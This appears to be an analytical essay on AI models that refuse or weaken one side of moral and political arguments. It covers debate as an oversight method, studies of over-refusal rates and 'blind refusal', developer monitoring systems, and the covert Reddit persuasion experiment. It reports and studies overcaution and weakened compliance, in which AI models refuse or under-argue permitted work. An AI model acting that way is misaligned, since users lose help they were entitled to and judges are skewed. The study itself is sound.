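People judging a debate tend to lean towards the side that made its full case, and they have the most trouble correcting for this when they don't know that the other side held back. Models' rates of refusing to write political arguments have ranged from zero to more than three-quarters. Some of those refusals have since disappeared. Much less is known about how well models argue for unpopular moral positions when they agree to write.

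### Why debate needs evenly matched advocates

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate between two AI agents, judged by a human, as a way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. One agent wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose whatever the other conceals. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say may hold in some settings and fail in others.

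"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents argue over where someone should go on holiday. The agent recommending Alaska raises the wait for a passport as an objection to Bali, and the other agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If a developer had trained the second agent never to mention expedited passports, the judge would choose Alaska for a bad reason, despite hearing nothing false.

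A formula from the paper shows what has gone wrong. Let x be the first agent's statement, y the second agent's reply, and H(q, x, y) the event that the judge sides with the first agent on question q. If both play perfectly, the first agent wins a two-step debate when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or in words, when there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y. If a safeguard removes some of the replies, x has to survive only the ones that are left, and the first agent can win with a statement that a forbidden reply would have defeated. If the safeguard removes all of them, the formula shrinks to ∃x H(q, x). The first agent then needs only to find something that persuades the judge, as any lone salesman does.

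Irving and colleagues prove that an idealised judge who can check only simple steps could settle much harder questions by watching a long debate than by listening to one adviser. That advantage comes from the two sides answering each other in turn, so it disappears when one side can't reply.

A debate also follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. A single game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best, because each player would have exploited the other's mistakes. A game against someone who had to skip every third turn would be poor evidence. The proposal therefore assumes that both agents use "the best arguments available", and it relies on training both of them to win. A committee that requests two essays from a commercial model cannot be sure of getting the best arguments for each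 side, because the developer has also trained the model to avoid certain content.

Comparable effort needn't produce equally persuasive essays. One position may simply have better arguments, and a fair debate should show that.

### Two debaters or one adviser

Experiments support the idea that people judge claims better when both sides are argued. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports tests on little-known scientific and technological topics, with 507 participants across all conditions. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, the share did not change detectably (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). *AI Debate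 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar result for disputed claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9 percent after a debate and fell by 1.3 percent after a session with one adviser.

Of these arrangements, the single adviser most resembles a refusal, since people heard only one side. But the 2026 experiment doesn't show how useful a half-hearted opponent would be, because the same model argued both sides freely in its debates.

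Other results are less encouraging. According to the same paper's review of the field, short debates in the earliest tests didn't help people answer hard questions about a text, but later debates helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games in which a weaker overseer tried to check a stronger system. Debate did best, but success in every game fell as the stronger system improved. A judge who is far less able than the debaters would probably also struggle to notice that one of them was holding back.

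Replacing the human judge with a model doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

Moral questions have no answer key for scoring judges, but we can still work out how far a missing argument would shift a careful judge's view.

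### A worked example

Suppose a committee member thinks two opposed positions, A and B, are equally likely to be right, so her odds on A are 1 to 1. Each essay she reads shifts the odds toward its own side by a factor that is larger the more convincing she finds it. Say the full case for A multiplies her odds on A by 3, and the full case for B divides them by 4.

After reading both, her odds on A are 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 43 percent (0.75 ÷ 1.75), so she leans slightly towards B. The table shows how her conclusion changes if a model refuses to argue one side or argues it weakly.

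| What the model writes | Final odds on A | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases at full strength | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Full case for A, B weakened from 4 to 1.5 | 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 | 67% |
| Full case for A, B refused, and she ignores the gap | 3 | 75% |
| Both cases weakened to 1.5 | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 | 50% |

With the weakened essay, she moves from leaning against A to thinking it twice as likely as B. She makes no mistake in her reasoning, since she gives each essay the weight it deserves as written. If the other members reasoned as she did, the committee would vote the other way.

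Weakening both cases leaves her at 50 percent, only 7 points from where a full debate would have taken her. She has learned nothing, which is a real loss, but nobody has pushed her towards either side.

The arithmetic simplifies real deliberation. People don't multiply odds in their heads, and the force of a reply depends on the argument it answers, so two essays aren't independent pieces of evidence. The number 4 also measures how convincing this judge finds the case for B. If half of that came from invented statistics, a model that removed them would be helping her. The example shows the damage from losing good arguments, so a developer defending a weakened essay should be able to explain what was wrong with the parts the model left out.

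### Why a refusal is easier to correct for

The refusal in the table does more damage than the weakened essay, but only because the judge ignores the missing case for B. A judge who notices the gap can allow for it, even if she can't find B's case elsewhere. If she guesses that the full case would have multiplied B's odds by between 2 and 6, her belief in A should be between 33 and 60 percent. That range is wide, but she can see from it that the question is open.

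A weakened essay is harder to correct for, even if she knows that models sometimes hold back. Suppose she reads a weak essay for B and thinks it equally likely that the model held back and that B's case really is weak. Her best estimate is halfway between 43 and 67 percent, or about 55. That is still 12 points too favourable to A if the model held back, and 12 points too hard on A if it didn't. She can't recover the missing argument by being suspicious, and her suspicion gives undeserved credit to positions that really are weak.

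A visible refusal can mislead too. Levy's argument about invitations to speak applies in reverse, because a judge may take a refusal as a sign that informed people reject B. If that raised the odds on A by another half, her belief in A would reach 82 percent. A more suspicious judge might conclude that the company is hiding the truth. Both reactions are less likely if the model explains that it refuses such requests for every side, since that rule is not evidence about which side is right.

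A model that will write only part of a case should say what it has left out. If it writes "I haven't included the arguments about particular religious groups," readers know which arguments to look for elsewhere. This disclosure adds almost no safety risk, because a propagandist learns only that something is missing.

### Do models argue worse for views they reject?

A model might weaken one side of a debate without any rule requiring it to, by arguing better for the positions it favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no agreed answer. They began with 250 moral scenarios and 50 other contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views several times in different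 words, and kept the 145 questions on which each model answered consistently.

The models then debated one another, taking both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given as their own. People who want the strongest argument for a view may therefore not get it from a model that disagrees with that view.

However, when Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of a question, GPT-5 usually rated the argument against that model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Models also tended to cite more evidence and attack their opponents more when they argued against their own view.

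Carro and colleagues suggest that the effort of lying leads to more elaborate arguments, though they doubt how well this idea applies to AI. A simpler explanation may be that the judge agreed with the debaters. When both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku picked the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, regardless of which debater argued for it. Models trained on similar text probably share many moral views, so a model defending its own opinion often had a sympathetic judge. If so, the experiment provides no evidence that these models held back when arguing for positions they rejected. But it had no human judges, and everyday dilemmas about promises and duties are unlikely to trigger a safeguard.

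Two of its other findings are useful to anyone arranging a debate. When a model could choose its side and knew that the judge had the opposite outlook, it often argued for the judge's view instead of its own. A committee should therefore assign the sides, because a model left to choose may argue for what the committee already thinks. When one model answered the other within each round, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. If the model writes both opening essays separately, neither side gets the last word.

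### Where models have refused to argue

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, ran into refusals while building a debating system from small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B declined to argue that "we should abandon marriage", and a small Qwen model declined many sensitive topics. An essay against marriage seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Some philosophers have argued that the state should stop recognising marriage, and a class on family ethics might well want to hear why.

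The refusals were easy to remove. Wang and colleagues trained the models on examples that GPT-4o wrote on 100 debate topics. This step alone raised Llama's score from 0.39 to 0.60 on their 0-to-1 measure of debating quality, but the examples also taught it to set out its reasoning, so fewer refusals can't explain the whole gain. Versions of Llama and Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning rarely refused to begin with. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to greater ability and partly to a higher tolerance for unsafe answers, so DeepSeek's retraining may also have removed some refusals that were worth keeping.

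*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on matched requests, though it was designed to test whether models write differently for men and women. Thirteen models received 150 requests for short political arguments, half for a policy and half against it, on subjects such as lowering the voting age to 16. Each model received every request twice, once for a female audience and once for a male one.

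The last column of the table below, calculated from their figures, shows how often a debate would have only one side if a model's refusals fell at random on the cases for and against.

| Model | Refused overall | Female audience | Male audience | Debates left with one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 84.7% | 69.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.7% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% | 49% |
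| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If refusals were random, a model that refused about half of its requests would leave the most debates one-sided. GPT-5 refused the most, but on that assumption it would have left fewer debates one-sided than Claude Opus 4.1, because it would usually have refused both sides. Refusals probably aren't random, and a model that refuses whole topics would leave fewer debates one-sided, while one that tends to refuse a particular kind of position would leave more. Pauli and colleagues break down refusals by audience but not by side, so their figures don't show which of these happened.

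Targeting may explain many of the refusals. Every request named a male or female audience, and the researchers told each model that it was a rhetorician skilled at persuading different groups. OpenAI's October 2025 rules forbid political persuasion aimed at a demographic group, so GPT-5 may have been doing what OpenAI wanted. None of the 13 models refused to write personal messages, such as one asking a colleague to swap shifts. But a rule about targeting doesn't explain why GPT-5 refused 23 more of the 150 requests when the audience was female. Women who wanted to hear a political case would have had a harder time getting one than men.

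The other ten models answered almost every request. To compare them on the same requests, Pauli and colleagues left out ten for which at least one model gave no usable answer. These included requests to argue against same-sex marriage and legal recognition of non-binary genders, but also requests to argue for gender quotas in parliament and more foreign aid. They left out both sides on gender-neutral bathrooms. On most of the other affected topics they left out only one side, and the omissions didn't consistently favour the left or the right.

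Some of these refusals have probably gone. Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, a month before Anthropic dropped its ban on political advocacy. Claude Opus 4.7 did not wrongly refuse any requests in Anthropic's election test in April 2026. The two tests used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much changed. Newer models also don't always refuse less. GPT-5 refused some requests, but the older GPT-4.1 refused none.

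Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. It refused only about one in 75 requests on ordinary policy, but it refused to write an essay against marriage. One refusal is too few to estimate a rate, and the two teams worded their requests differently. Still, the results suggest that a model can appear permissive when tested on a list of political issues, yet refuse to argue for a harmless moral position that no party defends.

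### What an even-handedness score covers

Before each launch, Anthropic tests how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially its models respond to prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent. Anthropic trains the models to treat opposing views with equal depth and rigour, and adds instructions about neutrality to conversations in its own app. It has published the method and the prompts, so outsiders can repeat the test.

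Comparing the essays for the two sides is a good way to find weakened compliance, because a weak essay is much easier to recognise beside a strong one. The comparison would miss two equally weak essays, though scoring their thoughtfulness should catch some of those. As with wrongful refusals, a high average can hide a concentrated problem. An average of 95 percent could mean small flaws in many answers, or almost no help for one side of a few issues.

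A political spectrum also represents moral disagreement poorly. It covers abortion and gun control well because large groups of people argue about them and would complain about unfair treatment. But no party represents the view that having children is wrong (antinatalism), that people in rich countries must give away most of what they earn, or that killing an animal for food is as bad as killing a person. Most people find at least one of these views absurd, but philosophers defend versions of them.

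A model that learns to be fair between political parties may also be fair to views such as antinatalism, but a political test can't show whether it is. A model may even score well on such a test by treating only mainstream opinions as reasonable. A better test would add positions from moral philosophy and apply the standard in Claude's constitution, that people who hold a view should recognise the case made for it. Antinatalists are rare, but the test would need only a few to judge the case made for their view. Anthropic is working with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a wider review of how its models handle freedom of expression. That review could include positions of this kind.

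### Seeing the reasons and refusing anyway

Two studies of related behaviour suggest how a model might treat an unpopular moral case. Neither of them measures moral debate.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience. One case involved a journalist working under an authoritarian censor. In others, landlords, employers or schools applied rules unfairly or had no right to make them. Across 18 model configurations, the models failed to help 75.4 percent of the time, counting replies that offered sympathy or general information but left the person unable to do what they had asked about.

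Many of the requests involved knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands, which is a good reason for caution. But the models failed to help with 59.6 percent of the requests that involved no such knowledge. In more than half of all refusals, the model discussed whether the rule should be obeyed and then declined anyway. The true share is probably lower, because the AI judge that classified the replies overcounted such discussion.

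If models behave the same way in debates, they may understand the case for an unpopular position and still not write it. But a model could reasonably be stricter about helping someone break a rule, which is an act with consequences, than about writing an essay, which leaves the decision to its readers. Pattison and colleagues also excluded any case in which a reasonable person might defend the rule, so their study didn't cover the contested questions that people debate.

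The results also show that fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests to evade bad rules, more than any other model, but it also helped with a third of requests to evade good ones.

In the other study, a stress test of behaviour specifications, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found that all five OpenAI models they tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. They think this conflicts with the Model Spec's rule about arguing from any point on an opinion spectrum, and with its tobacco example. The refusals are easier to justify than that comparison suggests, because the claim about vaccines is mainly factual and the evidence is against it. An essay arguing that parents should decide whether to vaccinate their children would be a fairer test, because it could concede every fact about safety and argue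 only about who has the right to choose.

OpenAI has since replaced those five models, so the refusal may no longer occur. A second finding is more about how people write and check the rules. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then gave useful advice on staying safe, while others offered nothing more. The AI judges that checked the replies against the Model Spec passed them all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules are too coarse to separate a good answer from a poor one. A check of that kind could pass both a strong essay for one side of a moral question and a weak one for the other.

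## Can rules restrict deception, targeting and scale instead of positions?

Rules can mostly restrict deception, targeting and scale instead of positions. A developer can let its model argue any side of a moral question and still forbid false facts, hidden authorship, the exploitation of personal weaknesses and mass distribution. Anthropic has moved most of its political rules in this direction, and OpenAI has moved some. But an honest, signed argument can still recruit for violence, so a developer also needs a few rules about what a text urges people to do. A model also can't detect most fake accounts or mass mailings from one conversation, so a company has to monitor its customers to catch them. That monitoring may discourage people from exploring unpopular views.

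### One essay, four tests

Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing that people should be free to sell a kidney. Nearly every country forbids this, though Iran has a legal scheme that pays donors. Its arguments are that patients die waiting for transplants, that most healthy people can live well with one kidney, and that the law already lets people risk their lives for pay on fishing boats and in mines. The user then asks for four additions, and each one fails a different test.

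| Test | What it blocks | What the user can still have |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | An invented study showing that sellers outlive other people | The essay with real evidence |
| Hidden authorship | A byline for a dialysis nurse who doesn't exist | The essay under the user's own name |
| Personal weakness | A letter pressing a man who is behind on his rent to sell before he loses his flat | An essay for the general public |
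| Mass distribution | 5,000 rewordings for a government consultation, each from a supposed citizen | The essay as one submission |

The argument passes every test, and so would an essay against kidney sales. One can check whether a rule concerns conduct by changing only the position and seeing whether the answer changes. Claude seems to have failed a check like this in 2026. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Tang (2026) reports on a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Local laws against insulting rulers may explain some of these refusals, but a rule about conduct would treat all five pamphlets alike.

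The test for hidden authorship can easily rule out legitimate pen names. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* essays in 1787 and 1788 as "Publius". The name claimed no false expertise and didn't exaggerate how many people shared their views. Someone who disagrees with their own church or government may need the same protection. A good rule would therefore forbid invented credentials, concealed sponsors and fake crowds of supporters, but allow pen names. Anthropic bans fake personas that mislead people about "origin or attribution", which could cover Publius if read strictly.

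### Writing for a particular reader

A rule against targeting would forbid much ordinary good writing. An advocate of kidney sales would discuss the risks of the operation with surgeons, and whether people own their bodies with a church group. Good teachers also adapt their explanations to their students. Experiments have mostly found that demographic tailoring adds little persuasive power, so banning it would also prevent little harm.

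A narrower rule would forbid exploiting a weakness, but the case of the man who is behind on his rent shows how hard exploitation is to define. His debt is relevant because it is why the money would help him, and opponents of kidney sales would also mention it as a reason to protect him. The letter becomes unfair when it pressures him, for instance by giving him until Friday to decide or telling him that a good father wouldn't hesitate. A fair letter could discuss his debt, describe the surgical risks and leave him time to think.

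Another approach is to require disclosure. Under the European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising, advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must tell recipients the main criteria and the logic behind them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) recommends this approach as a starting point for rules on persuasive AI. It suggests that a model could test a single letter by asking whether it would still work if the writer explained his choices in it. The writer could tell a surgeon that he had concentrated on surgical risk because of the surgeon's job, but telling a reader that he had set a deadline because she was frightened of eviction would ruin the letter. A tactful friend would also pass the test, since he could tell a widow that he had left out the hospital details to spare her.

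### What a one-sided brief owes its reader

A model can avoid inventing studies without weakening any honest argument. Selective emphasis is harder to judge, because every advocate chooses which facts to mention. In 2002 Madhav Goyal and colleagues published a survey of 305 people who had sold a kidney in Chennai, India. Nearly all had sold to pay off debts, but about three-quarters were still in debt when interviewed, and average family income had fallen by a third.

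An advocate may omit a fact that counts against his conclusion, but not one that would overturn the impression his own words create. An essay that defended kidney sales purely on grounds of personal liberty could fairly leave out this survey, because it would make no claim about how sellers fare. But if the essay mentioned that people in Chennai had sold kidneys to pay off their debts, and said nothing more about them, the sentence would be true and most readers would still wrongly assume that the debts were gone. The advocate might do better to include the survey and argue that sellers had no protection from brokers who cheated them because sales in Chennai were illegal.

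This distinction would also help developers interpret their own rules. Anthropic forbids "false or misleading" information on medical and scientific subjects. If "misleading" covered every omission, any one-sided essay about kidneys could break the rule. Advocates on both sides could follow the rule and still argue their case if it covered only half-truths like the sentence about debts.

A fair brief needs accurate facts, real sources that support the claims attributed to them, and a plain statement that it argues one side. It doesn't have to include counterarguments. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers show why. In a contested hearing, lawyers may not make false statements, but they can generally leave it to the other side to bring out unhelpful facts. If the other side is absent, they must tell the judge every material fact they know, including those that hurt their client.

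By the same reasoning, a model that writes one of two opposing briefs can omit objections to its side, because the other brief will raise them. A model that answers an open question about kidney sales should include the objections, because it is the reader's only adviser. A request for a single brief falls between these cases. The model can argue the assigned side as strongly as possible and then offer, outside the brief, to write the opposing one.

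### Does a label inform readers or weaken the case?

Telling people that an AI wrote something seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average, and the shift was about the same whether people thought the author was an AI, thought it was a human expert, or had no information about the author.

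Telling people what an AI is trying to do reduces its persuasive effect much more than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a campaign's chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no notice and by 13.1 when they saw a prominent AI label. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's goal and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, which probably explains why the label alone didn't reduce persuasion. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but the experiment suggests that such notices will do little to limit persuasion.

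A general warning can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present facts selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut attitude change by 48 percent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

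But people who change their minds less aren't necessarily better informed. A warning might lead them to check claims and reject the weak ones, or to discount everything, including good arguments. Neither experiment measured which happened. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who saw the full notice argued back more in their minds, which suggests they were thinking about the case. However, the notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose, and some of them may have resented that.

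The label "this essay argues one side" should hinder a seminar very little, because its members asked for the essay. Developers should label the essays on both sides, though, since labeling only one would favor the other. The committee member in the earlier example ended 43 percent confident in position A after reading two full-strength essays. The essay for A multiplied her odds by 3, and the essay for B divided them by 4. If labels halved the force of both essays, reducing those factors to their square roots, she would end at 46 percent. If only the essay for B carried a label, she would end at 60 percent.

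Labels can also fail or backfire. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made accurate science writing seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed warnings about a flattering chatbot changed what people thought of it but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. This may be because flattery works by making people feel understood, which a warning doesn't change. If so, a label is a poor substitute for a rule against exploiting people's feelings.

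A fair brief should include caveats that correct a mistake a reader might otherwise make, even when nobody asks for them. These belong inside the argument, unlike a label, which sits above it. In a brief on kidney sales, one such caveat is "These figures come from a regulated scheme and may not apply elsewhere." A model should leave out remarks such as "Many people find this view deeply offensive" unless the user wants them, because they add nothing about kidney sales and interrupt the case.

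### Honest arguments for violence

A recruitment leaflet for an armed group can pass all four tests, so a developer who wants a model to refuse to write it needs a rule about the action the leaflet promotes. Developers can define most of their remaining content limits the same way.

| Limit | Act the text performs | Thesis that people can still defend |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Urges readers to attack a person, group or place | Violence is sometimes justified |
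| Recruitment | Asks readers to join, fund or help a violent group | The grievances the group cites are real |
| Dehumanisation | Calls people vermin or invites contempt for them | A disputed claim about rights or moral status |

An example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows the difference between discriminating and arguing for a position. The model should decline to write "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate but write the rest. Publishing those words would turn people away because of their race. That objection doesn't apply to an essay arguing that the law should let people choose their housemates for any reason, even if readers strongly dislike its conclusion.

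In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the Swedish writer Andreas Malm argues that the climate movement should be willing to destroy property. The book contains no instructions for doing so. Anthropic forbids promoting "any act of violence" against people, animals or property. If "promote" means urging someone to carry out an attack, Claude could write an essay defending Malm's thesis. If it also covers arguing that such attacks can be right, Claude couldn't defend Malm's thesis or the suffragettes who smashed windows. The narrower reading carries a risk, because the essay might convince a reader to damage a pipeline. A developer who accepts that risk for the sake of debate should still stop the model from naming a target or encouraging a user who says he is about to attack a pipeline.

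Dehumanisation is the hardest limit to define without restricting positions. A model can usually leave the insults out of an argument about moral status and keep the reasoning. But someone can argue politely for putting Christians in camps, so refusing to write that argument means refusing its thesis. A developer would be more honest to list a few such exceptions openly, such as proposals to imprison or kill people for their religion, than to stretch words like "hateful" or "manipulative" to cover them. Users could then see which positions the developer had excluded and argue about the list.

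### What a model can see

A model can enforce some of these rules without help, because the evidence is in the request or in its own reply.

| Rule | Can the model apply it in one conversation? | Is account-level evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No invented facts or sources | Mostly, if it can check them | Rarely |
| No calls to attack or recruit | Usually | Sometimes, to judge the danger |
| No exploitation of a weakness | Only if the user mentions the weakness | Sometimes |
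| No fake authors or crowds | Only if the user mentions them | Usually |
| No mass distribution | Rarely | Nearly always |

Of deception, targeting and scale, scale is the least visible in a request, because a user can ask for one essay and then send it to a million people with ordinary mailing software. OpenAI acknowledges that spam and scams are hard to address through model behaviour because they depend on how the text is used afterwards.

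Scale is the weakest reason to refuse an honest text, since newspapers and churches have long addressed large audiences. Anthropic forbids mass automated messages to voters if they hide that they come from an AI. OpenAI prohibits mass campaign messages even if the sender discloses their source. Anthropic's rule fits the conduct-based approach better because it allows honest mass communication. A developer could still treat high volume as a reason to look for fake identities.

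Anthropic's monitoring system summarizes individual interactions, then condenses those summaries into further summaries. This can expose a click farm, a business that sells fake online engagement, even when no single request looks suspicious. Anthropic also instructs the system to flag obviously harmful uses that its list of harms doesn't precisely describe.

### What monitoring costs

The same method could make a curious person look dangerous. Suppose a philosophy student spends a term asking for the best defences of infanticide, slavery and political assassination. Each request is plainly academic, but a summary of the whole account might read like an extremist's profile. An instruction to flag anything harmful makes this mistake more likely than a search for fake identities would.

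If the system flags a user, a stranger may read what they wrote. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users about this in the interface. Some reviewed chats could be kept for up to three years after the user deleted them, and some safety scores for seven years.

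Reviewers can also refer users to the police. After the killings in Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that software had detected the killer's account and that a human reviewer had then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to alert the police. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. That could save lives, but it also gives reviewers more room to misread someone who is only exploring an argument. Monitoring also missed the killer's second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

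Governments can also ask for stored conversations. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. These limits offer real protection, but someone whose opinion is illegal in their own country may not want to rely on them.

Such fears can change what people are willing to say. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users news stories on sensitive topics over six weeks, and randomly varied whether each story mentioned data surveillance. When it did, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13 percent. These effects are small,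 and the study didn't involve chatbots. But Festic and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jonathon Penney, which found that visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles dropped significantly after the 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. People with unpopular questions may react more strongly than the average user, because they have more to lose if someone finds out.

Companies can reduce these drawbacks by looking for coordination before they look at opinions. Near-identical requests from dozens of accounts, or software that posts replies automatically, are signs of a campaign, whatever position it promotes. A company could require such a sign before anyone read a user's essays, except where there was a threat to someone's life. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which deals with psychological harm from chatbots, proposes checking only the AI's replies, avoiding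 routine human review, and drawing no conclusions about individual users. Checking only replies would work well for false claims and abuse, which are visible there, but it would miss most fake crowds because each reply might be a good essay on its own.

Christakis proposes that companies notify users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to human review, and that they offer a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with strict limits on storage and minimal human access. People exploring unpopular moral views could use something similar, but so could propagandists. A cap of perhaps ten essays a day would leave enough for a seminar and make the mode nearly useless for producing thousands of posts. A propagandist could still distribute one good essay widely, and the company would be less likely to notice.

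## Should moral deliberation get access to arguments refused elsewhere?

A citizens' assembly should be able to hear the best case for every position it has to consider, but special access to an AI model is usually a poor way to provide it. An assembly needs to publish what its members read, so a developer that gives it an essay is in effect giving that essay to the public. Human advocates, existing texts and briefs released together can supply most of the arguments a model refuses to write. They help least with arguments that could harm their readers.

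A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. France convened one on the end of life in December 2022. Its 184 members met for 27 days, and about three-quarters came to favour legal help to die. Suppose another assembly takes up the same question and wants a written case for each of four positions: keeping a ban, allowing help to die for the terminally ill, extending it to people whose suffering is mental, and offering it to any competent adult who asks. Leading models would probably argue the first two well. But Anthropic forbids customers to promote suicide, so Claude might hedge the last two or decline to write them.

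### How much safer is an assembly?

Members of an assembly know that each brief is advocacy, and they can read the opposing briefs on the same day. Both conditions matter. Telling people a chatbot's goal and instructions roughly halved its effect in the British experiment on campaign chatbots. Members who can read the other side's case also don't have to think of every objection themselves.

Keeping the text within the assembly is much harder. Members can photograph a brief with their phones, and a leaked copy may circulate without its label or the briefs that answered it. Secrecy would also damage the assembly. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly streamed its public sessions on abortion and published the papers that experts gave its members, and in 2018 the country held a referendum on the question. If members had changed their minds after reading secret essays, voters would have had good reason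 to distrust them.

An assembly should therefore treat every brief as a public document, which limits what special access can achieve. The assembly can't safely circulate a brief that would be too dangerous to publish, and the developer has little reason to refuse anyone a brief that would be acceptable in public. Private access makes more sense for work done before publication, such as testing rough drafts on volunteers to see which passages mislead them.

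### Verified access

Developers already adjust safeguards for some users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers. The first covers defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and is open to individuals and organisations. The second covers authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a system, and the third covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply for these two tiers, which allow up to 75 and 25 approved users respectively. Applicants prove who they are, describe their work and, in most cases, let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse.

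OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers about biology that could be used for good or harm, but still blocks help with weapons. Anthropic also has a life-sciences programme. No developer appears to offer a similar programme for research on persuasion or deliberation, although Anthropic presents its two programmes as examples and could add another.

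Such a programme could keep firm limits like Anthropic's without any loss to an assembly. Anthropic bars election interference in every cyber tier. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows tailored contracts with some government bodies, for instance for foreign intelligence analysis, but keeps the ban on disinformation campaigns.

It could also copy what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which a security firm's staff operate Claude for a customer. The customer never prompts the model and receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. An assembly's secretariat could request the four briefs from the model, check their facts and give them to the members, so that none of the 100 members could use the less restricted model to produce a thousand posts. Members would get a full case for the fourth position. The main risk is that a staff member with strong views might put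 more work into one brief than another.

Anthropic would decide who got access, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An assembly that lost access halfway through might have briefs for only two of the four positions, so it should obtain all four before members read any.

The cybersecurity precedent is a poor guide to authorisation. An in-house team that wants the second tier must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance, but nobody has that kind of authority over a moral question.

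A respected institution may also fail to tell its audience what is happening. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on a Reddit debating forum without telling them. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* summarises one defence of the study, that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. A university could easily pass an identity check, so a deliberation programme should ask for proof that participants will know what they are reading.

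### Who decides which views are debatable?

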